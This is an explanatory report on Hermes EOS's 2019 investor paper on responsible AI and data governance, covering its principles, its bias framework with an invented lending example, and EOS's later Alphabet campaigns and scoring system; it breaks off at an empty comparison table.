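# The 2019 Hermes EOS paper on responsible AI and data governance, and its later revisions

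## Who EOS is and why it wrote about AI in 2019

*Investors' Expectations on Responsible Artificial Intelligence and Data Governance* (2019), by Chow, Frame and colleagues, sets out what shareholders should ask of companies that use artificial intelligence (AI). Data governance means a company's rules and controls for obtaining, owning, using, sharing and protecting data. Hermes EOS, a London firm that talks to listed companies on behalf of pension funds and other large investors, published the paper on 25 April 2019, according to its web page of the same title (2019). The page presented AI as an environmental, social and governance (ESG) issue. The paper offered investors six principles and a longer framework of questions. The firm became EOS at Federated Hermes in 2020, and "EOS" here refers to it under both names. EOS has rewritten its expectations twice since the paper, in 2022 and 2025.

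### How a stewardship service works

Stewardship is the use of investors' rights and influence to affect how companies behave. A large pension fund may own shares in thousands of companies, too many to hold a serious conversation with each, and if it tracks an index it cannot easily sell the ones that worry it. So it hires a service such as EOS. The fund keeps its shares, and EOS talks to companies on behalf of all its clients together, which gives a company's chair more reason to meet with EOS than with a single fund.

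EOS calls its clients' combined holdings "assets under advice", but it does not manage this money and cannot sell any of it. In the small print of the 2019 paper, it also states that it does not give investment advice. The total was US$2.4 trillion across more than 25,000 holdings on 31 December 2025, according to EOS at Federated Hermes' *Activities & Outcomes Report 2025* (2026). Some of those are corporate bonds and money market holdings, which carry no vote at a company's annual meeting, so EOS has less voting weight than the total suggests.

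Most of EOS's work is engagement, which means talking with a company to try to change what it does. EOS surveys its clients every year and draws up a three-year plan. It then picks about 300 companies from the clients' pooled holdings for its core programme, based on the size of the holding, how financially serious the risk is and how likely talks are to make progress. In 2025 it engaged 859 companies and spoke to each company in the core programme five times on average. EOS believes that change comes from access to the board. It reached the chief executive or the chair at 73 of the 300 core companies that year, though it also relies on other directors, such as the heads of board committees.

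Each objective passes through four milestones: EOS raises the concern, the company accepts that it is serious, the company produces a credible plan, and the company carries the plan out. In 2025, EOS worked on 1,361 objectives, recorded progress of at least one milestone on 711, and completed 169. These are EOS's own judgements. EOS sends its case studies to the companies for a fact-check, which should catch errors about what a company did but cannot show whether the company would have done the same thing without EOS's involvement.

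EOS at Federated Hermes' *Policy & Context Disclosure* (2026) cites academic support for the method. *Shareholder Engagement on Environmental, Social, and Governance Performance* (2021), by Barko and colleagues, used EOS's data and, according to EOS's summary, found higher sales growth on average after successful engagements. The finding as summarised leaves the direction of causation unclear, because EOS chooses companies partly by how likely engagement is to succeed.

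Votes give EOS leverage in its talks with companies. Clients who take the voting service adopt EOS's guidelines. EOS concentrates its staff on the hardest or most important decisions, building on research from ISS, a firm that analyses company resolutions for shareholders. In 2025 the service covered 131,979 resolutions at 13,516 meetings, with at least one vote against management at 63% of those meetings. EOS also lobbies with its parent company. Together they answered or initiated 40 consultations with regulators, policymakers and industry bodies in 2025, reasoning that companies, lawyers and accountants would otherwise shape the rules without input from investors.

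Nearly all of the dialogue is private. Hermes EOS explained in its *Public Engagement Report Q1 2019* (2019) that its public reports contain few details because headlines could damage the trust between a company and its owners. Outsiders can check how EOS recommended voting at a given meeting, or what its staff said publicly at an annual meeting, but they mostly have to rely on EOS's own account of the other conversations.

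### From pension manager to US$2.4 trillion

According to EOS at Federated Hermes, its parent business began in September 1983 as the manager of the BT and Post Office pension funds. The parent formed a corporate governance team in 1996 and founded EOS in 2004, after pension funds asked for help becoming more active owners. Federated Investors, an American asset manager, bought 60% of the parent in 2018, so EOS already had an American majority owner when it published the AI paper in 2019. The two firms adopted the joint name Federated Hermes in 2020, and the American company has owned all of the British one since September 2021.

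At the end of March 2019, Hermes EOS had 32 staff, about 400 companies in its core programme and US$587.1 billion under advice. The amount under advice had reached US$877 billion by that December, according to EOS at Federated Hermes' *EOS Annual Review 2019* (2020). It has roughly quadrupled since the paper appeared, while the number of companies in the core programme has fallen by a quarter.

European law was pushing investors towards services of this kind. The amended Shareholder Rights Directive would require them to publish how they engaged and voted, or explain why they did not. EOS's parent surveyed asset owners and managers in December 2018, and only 3% of the 175 who replied believed they already met all the requirements. The sample was small and the firm sold services that could help investors comply, but the demand was real. At the end of 2025, pension plans made up 61% of EOS's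 client base. Clients in continental Europe and the United Kingdom together made up 70%, and American clients 8%.

The ownership structure creates conflicts of interest because EOS serves its parent's funds as well as outside clients. EOS may also have to press a company whose pension fund pays it fees. It keeps a register of these conflicts. The example it published for 2025 involved a company whose chief executive sat on the board of Federated Hermes, Inc. Dissident shareholders were trying to replace some of that company's directors. After escalating the matter internally, EOS applied its clients' policies in the dissidents' favour.

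### The authors

Christine Chow, Katherine Frame, Sonya Likhtman, Nicholas Spooner and Janet Wong, all members of EOS's engagement team, wrote the paper. Chow led the team's work on technology companies and Spooner led its work on utilities. Wong covered technology and finance, while Frame and Likhtman mainly covered consumer goods and healthcare. The paper has a chapter on each of those sectors, so it reads in part like notes from people who already covered these companies.

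Mark Lewis, a partner at the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, wrote the legal and regulatory parts. They cover only businesses based or operating in the United Kingdom, with references to EU law where it applied. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the House of Lords select committee on AI, wrote in the foreword that he hoped investors would treat the paper's requirements as "the new yardstick for corporate stewardship".

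### What prompted the paper

According to Chow and colleagues, EOS began talking with companies about data privacy and AI in April 2018, a month after newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested personal data from millions of Facebook profiles without the users' consent. Some of the privacy work probably began earlier. In its report on the second quarter of 2018, Hermes EOS (2018) said it had closed its talks with Microsoft on data management and with Apple on data privacy. It closed the Apple talks after the company launched a privacy website in the third quarter of 2017.

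EOS's talks with Google and Facebook had moved on to false information, targeted advertising and the algorithms behind both. EOS recommended that Google report on its major content controversies, and it supported a shareholder proposal for Facebook to report on its privacy controversies. Device addiction was another topic, which helps explain why a paper on AI governance covers gaming and shopping at such length.

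The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, and within days two campaign groups had complained about Google to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The CNIL fined Google €50 million on 21 January 2019, its first use of the higher penalties that GDPR allows. The CNIL's statement, which the European Data Protection Board republished as *The CNIL's restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019), gives the reasons. Google had scattered essential information over several documents, so users sometimes needed five or six steps to find it. It had also ticked the box for personalised advertising in advance and asked new account holders to agree to everything at once, although GDPR requires separate consent for each purpose.

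Chow and colleagues also listed a €10 million Italian fine on Facebook for misleading users about its data practices and a £500,000 British fine for failing to protect their data. All three penalties concerned personal data, and none was for a decision an algorithm had made about someone, so the cases support the paper's points about data governance better than its points about AI.

There was guidance on AI itself but hardly any law. An expert group set up by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, after a draft in December 2018. The group called for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and spelled this out in seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; environmental and societal well-being; and accountability. Companies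 had no legal duty to follow the guidelines. Lewis advised companies to track such initiatives anyway, because a court or regulator might later treat them as the standard for good practice.

In the paper's survey of policy, Chow and colleagues wrongly credited the Algorithmic Accountability Act to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. It was a bill in Congress. Wyden (2019), a Democratic senator, introduced it on 10 April with his colleague Cory Booker, and Yvette Clarke led the effort in the House of Representatives. The bill would have directed the FTC to write rules requiring companies to assess their automated decision systems for bias, accuracy, privacy and security, and to correct the problems they found. It went to the Senate commerce committee and advanced no further (U.S. Congress, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019*, 2019). The error matters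 to an investor weighing regulatory risk, because the FTC had proposed nothing and the bill had two Senate sponsors, both from the minority party.

The paper makes a smaller mistake about Britain, saying at one point that Parliament had announced plans to regulate social media. The document in question was a report by a House of Commons committee, which can only make recommendations. The government published its own proposal for a regulator, the *Online Harms White Paper*, in April 2019.

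### The case for investors

Chow and colleagues reasoned that pension funds should care about AI because companies in every sector were adopting it, governments were tightening the rules on data, and consumers were losing trust in business. They expected regulation and public expectations to affect companies' long-term value. Responsible use of AI would then become a "social licence to operate", the public acceptance that a business needs on top of its legal permits.

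There is good evidence that regulation was tightening, but it is less clear that this was costing shareholders much. When EOS took its concerns to Alphabet, Google's parent, that June, it put its clients' investment in the company at more than US$5.7 billion (Hermes EOS, 2019). The French fine was about 1% of what this one group of shareholders held. GDPR permits penalties of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, which for Alphabet would have run to billions, so the argument depends on what regulators might do later. It was reasonable in April 2019 to expect larger fines, since the law was only eleven months old.

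The step about trust rests on anecdote. The authors described incidents that annoyed users, and they cited Privacy International's finding that 61% of the phone apps it tested sent data to Facebook the moment a user opened them. But people can keep using a service they resent, and the authors gave no figures for lost customers, lost revenue or share prices that failed to recover.

EOS did claim research support for its point about the social licence, citing *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights* (2018) by Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues. But the finding it took from that work, that AI affects human rights in at least six scenarios, is a reason to worry about people and doesn't establish whether the companies responsible lose value. EOS was more candid in its wording, marking both central claims as opinion with "we expect" and "in our view". The claims are also in some tension with the paper's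 own principle that companies should put human safety before profit and revenue, which would be unnecessary if responsible conduct were always profitable. EOS could answer that it meant long-term value and that the conflict is with short-term profit, but the paper does not make that argument.

The paper's evidence on adoption is rather shaky, though it looks the most solid. Its main figure, that 37% of organisations had implemented AI, comes from a survey of more than 3,000 chief information officers by the consultancy Gartner. The headline in Gartner (2019) refers to AI already in use, but Gartner compared the 37% with a figure of 10% from four years earlier that included firms that "would do so shortly". The 25% that Gartner used for 2018 matches a number in Gartner (2017) that also included short-term plans. When Gartner (2018) separated the two groups, 4% of chief information officers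 had implemented AI and 46% had plans to. The 37% therefore probably includes plans as well. Chow and colleagues also repeated Gartner's statement that adoption had tripled in a year, although a rise from 25% to 37% is an increase of about half.

The situation has changed since 2019. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, 89% said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). The share is far lower across the whole American economy, where between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). EOS deals mostly with large listed companies, so the McKinsey figure is the better guide to AI use among them.

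Chow and colleagues went straight from the spread of AI to the claim that its social impact was "intricately linked" to long-term value. Wide use has proved a poor guide even to AI's direct financial effect. Only 37% of respondents to Tinkoff and colleagues' survey attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier.

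## What the 2019 paper asked of companies

Chow and colleagues condensed their requests into six principles, and EOS tested companies against these when it set objectives for its talks.

| Principle | What companies should do |
|---|---|
| Trust | Teach users their data privacy rights, give them control over their data and let them consent freely to its use |
| Transparency | Disclose how they track people and how they measure the strength of their data governance and the fair and safe use of AI; tell users when they use their data to score or screen them |
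| Action | Make all reasonable efforts, in good faith, to avoid unintended consequences, such as bias in data or modelling that leads to discrimination |
| Integrity | Avoid manipulating users or encouraging addiction to shopping, gaming or devices; warn about addiction; consider letting users opt out of targeted advertising |
| Accountability | Make clear who answers for AI, inside the company and among its partners; check suppliers and third parties; build systems that auditors can examine; take out insurance where possible |
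| Safety | Put human safety ahead of profit and revenue, especially in water, electricity, healthcare and transport |

The paper has no separate principle for privacy or fairness. It addresses privacy under the principles of trust and transparency, and also in the opt-out from targeted advertising and the checks on third parties. It addresses fairness mainly under action.

The privacy requests are more concrete than the one on bias. An investor can open an account with a company and see whether it asks for consent or mentions scoring, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it made "all reasonable efforts" against bias. A company whose system discriminates could still satisfy the action principle by showing that it had tried to prevent discrimination. Some of the other requests are weaker than they first appear. For example, EOS asked companies only to consider an opt-out from targeted advertising.

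### Legal and financial risks

EOS intended the principles for opening a conversation with a company. For longer talks, Chow and colleagues added a framework with a legal part and a social part. The lawyer Mark Lewis wrote the legal part, which has five headings and covers material issues, meaning those that can affect a company's finances or legal position.

Regulatory risk includes breaking data protection law, but Lewis also pointed to seemingly minor uses of AI, such as sifting job applications, which could expose any employer to discrimination claims. Amazon had already withdrawn a recruitment system that discriminated against applicants who were not men.

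Counterparty risk comes from suppliers and business partners, such as data brokers and cloud providers. A company that buys personal data without checking how the broker obtained it may unknowingly break GDPR, and a badly drafted contract may leave it to pay the full cost. Cybersecurity risk covers break-ins and data theft. Companies generally had to report a breach within 72 hours, and British rules on network security allowed fines of up to £17 million on search engines, online marketplaces and cloud providers.

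"Exploitation" here refers to intellectual property. A company may pay for an algorithm and then find that it doesn't own the rights, or that its existing software licences don't allow use with AI. Lewis warned that such a company might be unable to process its customers' transactions. Lewis's discussion of operational risk is almost entirely about contracts rather than system breakdowns. If a contract doesn't specify results, the company may have to keep paying for a system that never delivers them.

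Much of this is sound advice for buying any software, and an investor can use it without understanding machine learning. But Lewis did not estimate how likely each loss was or, apart from the £17 million ceiling, how large it might be. Investors could therefore use the list to check that a company had considered every item on it, but not to work out which risk threatened their money most.

### Bias, explainability and oversight

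The social strand is for meetings with the technical staff who build and monitor AI systems. It covers salient issues, which are potential breaches of human rights or social norms that rank among the most severe harms a company could cause. Chow and colleagues assumed that companies rarely intend such harm, so they told investors to look for bias in the data (input bias), the modelling (process bias) and the effects on people (outcomes bias).

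The 2019 paper considered the data the most important source. It said a company should be able to explain the objective function of each system, the quantity the system tries to maximise or minimise. The company should also know where its data came from and who owns it, keep monitoring any data brokers it uses, and record its reasons whenever it changes the inputs.

EOS said modellers should know their models' biases and have a systematic way to test for them, but were "not necessarily required to demonstrate that their models are unbiased". It wanted diverse modelling teams whose members challenge each other's choices. It also warned that elaborate controls could introduce new biases and make it unclear who was responsible for the result.

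EOS considered some bias unavoidable because people produce the data and make the judgements. It proposed to deal with this bias through explainability and oversight. Explainability means breaking a system's input, process and output into steps that people can understand, and it covers the principles of trust, transparency and action. Oversight covers integrity, accountability and safety. As part of oversight, EOS expected the board itself to oversee the responsible use of AI, with internal governance to support it.

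This grouping is weak because the action principle is about preventing discrimination, yet the only "action" under explainability is giving users genuine choices over their personal data. A clear explanation of a biased decision doesn't change the decision. Protection against discrimination therefore depends on how well the company tests its data and models, and EOS asked for much less than proof of this.

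### The lending example

Chow and colleagues used loans to explain the difference between an output and an outcome. American ZIP codes often reflect segregated communities, so a lender that uses them to judge creditworthiness may end up discriminating by ethnicity. The example comes from Hurley and Adebayo, who warned in *Credit Scoring in the Era of Big Data* that algorithms can combine neutral-looking data into a stand-in for race or gender.

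The paper's version is only a few lines long, but it can be followed through the whole social strand. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two districts, Northside and Southside, whose majority ethnic groups differ. The figures here and below are invented.

| Invented figures | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 700 |
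| Applicants the model approves | 780 | 500 |
| Approval rate | 78% | 50% |
| Good payers the model refuses | 80 of 800 (10%) | 245 of 700 (35%) |
| Defaulters the model approves | 60 of 200 (30%) | 45 of 300 (15%) |

An investor asking about input bias would want to know why the model uses postcodes, who supplied the data and whether the lender recorded its reasons. The lender might correctly reply that postcodes predict default here, since 20% of Northside applicants and 30% of Southside applicants would default. But the gap in approvals is 28 percentage points, compared with 10 points in defaults.

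For process bias, the modeller could retrain the model without postcodes and compare the results. If the gap hardly changes, other inputs are probably acting as proxies for postcode. Hurley and Adebayo mentioned the shops people use and their online social networks as possible proxies. The modeller should also compare error rates. In this case, the model rejects good payers from Southside far more often. The lender would have to estimate those rates, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

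The model's output is a recommendation to refuse 500 Southside applicants, and the outcome is what happens to them afterwards. The 245 good payers among them lose little if another lender offers them a loan on similar terms, but if every lender buys the same score, they may have to go without or borrow at a much higher price. The output is the same in both cases, and the lender can count it from its own records, but it has to look beyond those records to learn the outcome. The damage can also grow over time, because people without loans build up no repayment history, which leaves less evidence about Southside for the next version of the model.

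Explainability would require the lender to tell applicants that it is scoring them, and to explain which data it used and how the model reached its result. Oversight would require someone to decide whether refusing 35% of Southside's good payers is acceptable, and the board would have to know who that person is. EOS gave investors no figure to judge that decision against.

There is a good mathematical reason not to demand proof that a model is unbiased. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) examined three reasonable conditions for a fair score. Applied to loans, the first is that about 20% of people with a 20% risk score should default, whichever group they belong to. The second is that future defaulters should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who will repay should too. They proved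 that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups default at the same rate. Northside and Southside default at different rates, so any realistic score for them will break at least one condition. That doesn't excuse the particular gap in the table, and an investor could still ask how much of it the lender could remove.

Real loans are harder to judge than invented ones because gaps in approvals or interest rates may reflect real differences in risk. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) therefore compared the profits on about 80,000 personal loans from an American online platform whose model did not use race or gender. If a lender prices risk accurately, its loans to each group should earn about the same. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to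 women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%.

The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same data. The substitute underestimated the risk of default for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women, which would explain why Black borrowers got relatively cheap loans and women relatively expensive ones. Adding race and gender to the model corrected the errors, but American fair lending law forbids lenders from using them this way.

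Removing a suspect input such as the postcode therefore doesn't guarantee a fair result, and the remaining bias may run in an unexpected direction. The law also bars American lenders from collecting applicants' race or gender for loans of this kind, so the audit had to estimate them from names. EOS told investors to ask technology companies about error rates by gender and ethnicity but did not discuss how a company should get the data.

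### Requests to technology companies and other sectors

Chow and colleagues made their most specific requests in Appendix 2, where they applied both strands to technology companies. A company should be able to show that it has clear ownership of its data and explain why it introduced or discarded a type of data. It should disclose and explain changes to inputs and the retirement of algorithms. If a system might discriminate against a group, the company should be able to show that it has tested error rates across subgroups and made all reasonable efforts to reduce the differences.

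The appendix also covers the people who review violent or otherwise inappropriate content for social media companies. EOS wanted companies to look after reviewers' mental health and physical safety, train them on conscious and unconscious bias, and explain how they keep decisions consistent when the rules change frequently. The appendix lists these requests under outcomes bias, which is odd because they are partly about working conditions. They are still relevant to outcomes, since decisions about posts often depend on reviewers, who may be tired, as well as on algorithms.

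Most of the appendix lists things that a company "should be able to" explain or demonstrate. A company could do this in a private meeting with EOS without publishing anything. Investors might learn a good deal this way, but users and researchers could not check the answers.

The questions in the paper's technology chapter vary in quality. YouTube had deleted the accounts of people who posted videos of the game Pokémon Go, allegedly because its algorithms took "CP", short for combat points, to mean child pornography. The paper sensibly suggested asking how humans and AI shared responsibility for reviewing content, and how the company would avoid such errors in future. It also suggested asking how YouTube chose the people who appeared in its annual celebration video, a question that had little to do with long-term value or human rights.

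The chapters on other sectors are shorter and have no appendix of their own. EOS asked retailers to disclose how they use AI and how it may affect customers, and to have a clear procedure for assigning responsibility when something goes wrong. In the finance chapter, EOS noted that GDPR had left unclear whether people who opt out of data sharing would damage their credit scores. It also reminded asset managers that they remain responsible for an investment strategy even if the pattern behind it turns out to be random.

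On healthcare, the authors asked what should happen if the data show that poorer patients do worse after chemotherapy for end-stage cancer. An AI system might recommend against treating them, widening the inequality already reflected in its data. The authors admitted there might be no immediate solution, and suggested that investors ask companies to monitor both the outputs of their algorithms and the later consequences. The utilities chapter contains more description than requests. In it, the authors warned that several AI applications with competing aims could make power supplies less reliable, and that smart home devices would give utilities sensitive personal data they had not handled before.

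### How much the wording required

In the paper, EOS set no thresholds or deadlines and did not say it would recommend votes against directors at companies that fell short. A company that tested its models every week and one that tested them once a year could both claim to have a systematic approach. EOS also asked for board oversight without specifying a particular committee, a director with technical knowledge or regular reports to shareholders. It described the social strand as "work in progress" in a footnote, and Chow and colleagues invited readers to help develop it.

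The word "safety" also has more than one meaning in the paper. In the principle, it means protecting people from physical harm and keeping essential services such as water and electricity available. The framework adds that systems should produce outputs and outcomes as intended "under all circumstances". No machine learning system could meet that standard, which is hard to reconcile with the "reasonable efforts" that EOS accepted on bias. A system can also work as intended and still do harm. If the lender had meant to avoid the Southside applicants' district, for example, its system would have harmed them by working as intended. None of these meanings covers what many researchers call AI safety, which includes keeping highly capable systems under human control.

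There is a fair case for such general terms. Lewis argued that a technology's risk depends on its application, and that specific risks are hard to assess without knowing what a system is for. An error rate that would be harmless in a film recommendation could be disastrous in a driverless car. He offered the framework as a generic starting point. EOS also had a modest aim, according to its own account in *Case study by EOS at Federated Hermes*, which the investor network PRI published after shortlisting the project for an award. EOS wanted to make companies aware of the risks to privacy and of bias and discrimination, which a broad list of questions can do.

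Lewis's argument works well against a single pass mark for every system, but it is a weaker defence of asking for so little disclosure. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, had already proposed a format that would suit almost any model. A model card is a one- or two-page record of a model's intended uses, unsuitable uses and test results for different groups of people. It also gives results for combinations of traits such as age and sex, because a model may work well for women and for older people but badly for older women. Mitchell and colleagues set no pass mark either, and they let companies keep proprietary details private. Chow and colleagues cited model cards as good practice, but only for documenting a model's purpose. They could have asked every company to publish one for its most consequential systems and still let the acceptable error rate depend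 on the application.

EOS soon wanted more detail itself. Oliver Wyman's *Artificial Intelligence Applications In Financial Services* (December 2019), which EOS wrote with a law firm, an insurance broker and a consultancy, described the real challenge as moving from principles to practice. EOS at Federated Hermes' *Trusted AI Assessment* (2020) acknowledged the importance of "going beyond principles and sample question lists" and introduced a scoring system. EOS kept its six principles, however, and was still presenting them as the basis of its engagement four years after the paper appeared (EOS at Federated Hermes, 2023).

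## How EOS used the paper in 2019 and 2020, and how it was received

EOS made its most public use of the paper at Alphabet, less than two months after publishing it. Christine Chow spoke at the company's annual meeting on 19 June 2019. EOS cited the paper in its press release for the meeting as its statement of what it expected on AI governance.

### The campaign at Alphabet

EOS asked Alphabet's board to set up a committee on societal risk. It also wanted the company to include the views of employees and outsiders in its internal oversight of AI, and to report regularly on how violent content affected the people who reviewed it. The request for a committee was more specific than any request to boards in the paper.

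Shareholders were due to vote on a proposal for such a committee, and Chow spoke in favour. She argued that the board lacked the skills to oversee societal risk and should consider candidates with experience in statistics, neuroscience and social science. The audit committee's remit already included the social impact of technology, but EOS thought audit work left it too little time for the subject. The proposal won 8.8% of the votes cast for or against it, according to Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2019).

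In November 2019 EOS sent Alphabet a private letter asking for talks on human rights. More than 80 institutional investors, which managed or advised on nearly $10 trillion, signed it. That total may count some money twice, because a fund manager and a stewardship service can both include the same shares. Alphabet declined, according to Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2020). In that notice, the Boston investment adviser urged other shareholders to support the investors' next step.

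A group of investors filed a proposal for Alphabet's 2020 annual meeting to create a human rights risk committee. EOS describes itself as a co-lead filer, though the notice lists its parent, Hermes Investment Management, alongside Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge, Robeco of the Netherlands and NEI Investments of Canada. In the text published by NEI Investments (2019), the filers asked for a committee of independent directors to review how Alphabet's products affect human rights, "above and beyond legal and regulatory matters".

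The filers complained that Alphabet's human rights commitments covered Google but not sister companies such as Waymo, which makes driverless cars, and Verily, which does health research. They also argued that a loss of trust could be expensive, since advertising brought in more than 83% of Alphabet's revenue in 2019 and some advertisers had boycotted YouTube that year over paedophiles' comments on videos of children. The boycott is more concrete evidence about trust than anything in EOS's paper. But in the same notice, Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge reported that YouTube's advertising revenue had grown by 36% in a year.

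Alphabet's board recommended that shareholders vote against the proposed committee. The chairman, John Hennessy, wrote in the *Notice of 2020 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2020) that the company's AI Principles guided its work and that "in one case" it had worked with independent experts to assess new products' effects on human rights. ISS and Glass Lewis, another firm that advises shareholders on voting, supported the proposal, according to Morningstar's *Human rights on the ballot at Google*.

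### The 2020 vote count

The proposal failed on 3 June 2020 with 16.3% support, counting only votes for and against. In the case study that PRI published, EOS said this translated to "roughly 45% of the independent votes", because Alphabet's directors and executives controlled about 53% of the votes. Readers can check the claim against the count in Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2020) and the shareholdings that Alphabet (2020) disclosed before the meeting.

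| | Votes (millions) |
|---|---|
| For the committee | 102.4 |
| Against | 527.2 |
| Total votes that all shareholders could cast | 764.1 |
| Held by directors and executive officers | 403.0 |
| Held by everyone else | 361.1 |
| Cast for or against by everyone else, if all insiders voted against | 226.5 |

EOS's figure is right for the votes that outsiders cast for or against the proposal, since 102.4 million is 45% of 226.5 million. But those were only about 63% of the votes outsiders held, so the proposal's supporters held 28% of all outside votes. Both percentages assume that every insider voted against the proposal, and Alphabet did not disclose how individual holders voted.

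The answer also depends on who counts as independent. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, held about 39 million votes but was no longer a director, so the calculation counts him as independent. If he voted against the committee too, about 55% of the remaining votes cast were in favour.

None of this could have changed the result, because Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over 51% of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Under that structure, a shareholder proposal can only show the founders what other owners think.

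Support nearly doubled between the two meetings, but the proposals were different and the later one had sponsors on several continents. The 2020 proposal won the third-highest support of that year's ten shareholder proposals, behind those on voting rights and the election of directors. A related proposal to nominate an expert in human or civil rights to the board won less support, at 9%.

In November 2020 Alphabet turned its audit committee into an audit and compliance committee. EOS at Federated Hermes wrote in *EOS Stewardship* that the new charter required the committee to review sustainability, data privacy, and civil and human rights risks. EOS said this came "closer to meeting our request". Alphabet had already listed data privacy among the audit committee's responsibilities that April, and it assigned human rights risks to the committee that EOS had called too busy in 2019.

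This change is still the one most likely to have resulted from the campaign, because it came five months after the vote and dealt with the same subject. But EOS was one of several investors pressing for it, and Alphabet's employees had been protesting since 2018 about a military AI contract and a censored search engine for China.

### Questions for banks and insurers

During the Alphabet campaign, EOS applied the paper to finance. It wrote *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Financial Services* (December 2019) with the insurance broker Marsh, the consultancy Oliver Wyman and the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, which was also responsible for the legal part of the April paper. The report covers asset management, banking and insurance, and each part has questions for directors to discuss with their managers. It looks at uses such as chatbots, fraud detection, underwriting, algorithmic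 trading and hiring.

The authors kept the April paper's division of bias into input, process and outcome, and applied it to customer profiling and credit scoring. They put more weight on suppliers, arguing that a bank that buys a scoring system must understand the data used to train and test it. That standard is demanding because the seller may treat the data as a trade secret.

One of their examples, summarised by Oliver Wyman, concerns a British insurer that planned in 2016 to read first-time car owners' social media posts, infer their personalities and set their premiums accordingly. It abandoned the plan that November. The social media company said the scheme broke its privacy policy, which barred the use of its data for decisions about eligibility. Directors can ask of any outside data whether the supplier's terms allow the intended use.

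The paper covered AI's benefits as well as its risks, crediting AI with reducing human error and helping senior managers spot problems sooner. Two of its authors' firms had a commercial interest in the subject, because Marsh sells insurance and Oliver Wyman sells advice to the companies the paper addressed.

EOS also made an initial comparison of how well banks managed AI and data. It mentioned this work in the PRI case study but gave no scores or names.

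### The three lines of defence

EOS published its scoring system, the *Trusted AI Assessment*, in August 2020. EOS borrowed the phrase "three lines of defence" from risk management but arranged the lines differently. The phrase normally means that the people running a business manage its risks, separate risk and compliance teams check their work, and internal auditors independently check both.

| Line | Categories | What EOS assesses |
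|---|---|---|
| Strategy and operations | 8 | Business strategy, communications, customers, operations, technology, staff, information security and sustainable development |
| Risk, governance and audit | 3 | Whether the company discloses its risks realistically, who is accountable, and whether anyone certifies its systems |
| Ethics | 5 | Whether the company applies its AI principles, helps to shape wider standards and learns from them |

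The original model separates auditors from the people whose work they check, and moving audit into the middle line defeats much of that purpose. Ethical principles can't replace this separation, because someone still has to check whether the company follows them. EOS at Federated Hermes acknowledged that AI auditing was only just emerging and said it was working with specialists to develop it.

The tests for boards were a clear improvement on the 2019 paper. EOS would assess whether directors understood where the group used AI, and whether they had enough expertise or could call on someone who had it. It would also look at managers' responsibilities, conflicts of interest and pay. Under pay, an investor could ask, for example, whether an executive's bonus depends on launching an AI product by a certain date, which might discourage the executive from delaying the launch for more testing.

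EOS also asked operational questions, such as whether a company had full access to its own data, relied on too few cloud providers, or could isolate its systems during a cyberattack. It wanted companies to link their AI projects to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), but warned them against "SDG-washing", or claiming a social benefit that a project doesn't have.

The assessment covers testing in less detail. Chow and colleagues had asked technology companies to compare error rates across groups of people, but the 2020 document omits this comparison. EOS described the document as an outline of the scoring methods, but it contains no scale, weights or sample scores, so outsiders can't use it to score a company or tell whether good principles could make up for poor security.

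The 2019 paper by Chow and colleagues did not include the model, although EOS mapped each category back to the paper's principles and framework. EOS restated the model in 2025 with the order of the lines reversed. It presented the model alongside the 2019 paper, which makes the model easy to misdate.

### Press, awards and other investors

The trade press paid more attention to the Alphabet campaign than to the paper. The pension fund publication IPE, Information Age (*Hermes EOS calls on Alphabet to lead responsible AI*) and Funds Europe (*Hermes EOS urges Alphabet to lead responsible AI practice*, 2019) all drew on the same press release and quoted Chow's remark that Alphabet's power "has never been greater". None mentioned the April paper or carried a reply from Alphabet.

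EOS's entry was shortlisted for the PRI Awards 2020, a sign of approval from within the industry. PRI published case studies of all winning and shortlisted entries, but EOS wrote its own, so the shortlisting was not a check on the results.

EOS also listed invitations that followed the paper. Its staff spoke at the Institute of Business Ethics and HSBC, attended a meeting on AI and human rights with the OECD, and took part in an evidence session for a group of British parliamentarians. It contributed to a publication on responsible AI by ShareAction, a charity that campaigns for responsible investment. People working on the subject evidently thought EOS was worth hearing, but the invitations are weaker evidence of the paper's influence than other investors adopting its principles would be. The investors who joined the Alphabet campaign had backed a demand about human rights oversight, which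 they could support without having read the paper.

Investors in general had not taken up the subject by 2022. Minkkinen, Niukkanen and Mäntymäki (2022), in *What about investors?*, interviewed experts and found that AI was still relatively unknown to investors and that ESG analysts had no established practice for assessing its responsible use. *Integrating ESG and AI* (2024) concluded that most work connecting the two subjects concentrated on the environment and often neglected investors. Its authors had a reason to stress this gap because they were introducing a toolkit for investors, but their finding agrees with the interviews.

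The paper seems to have drawn little published criticism. That may reflect a small readership as much as agreement.

### How Ethos went further

Ethos, a Swiss foundation of more than 220 pension funds and other institutions, published its own expectations, *Corporate digital responsibility*, in November 2020. The document has seven principles and covers many of the same topics as EOS's paper, but it is stricter on several points.

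| Subject | EOS in 2019 | Ethos in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
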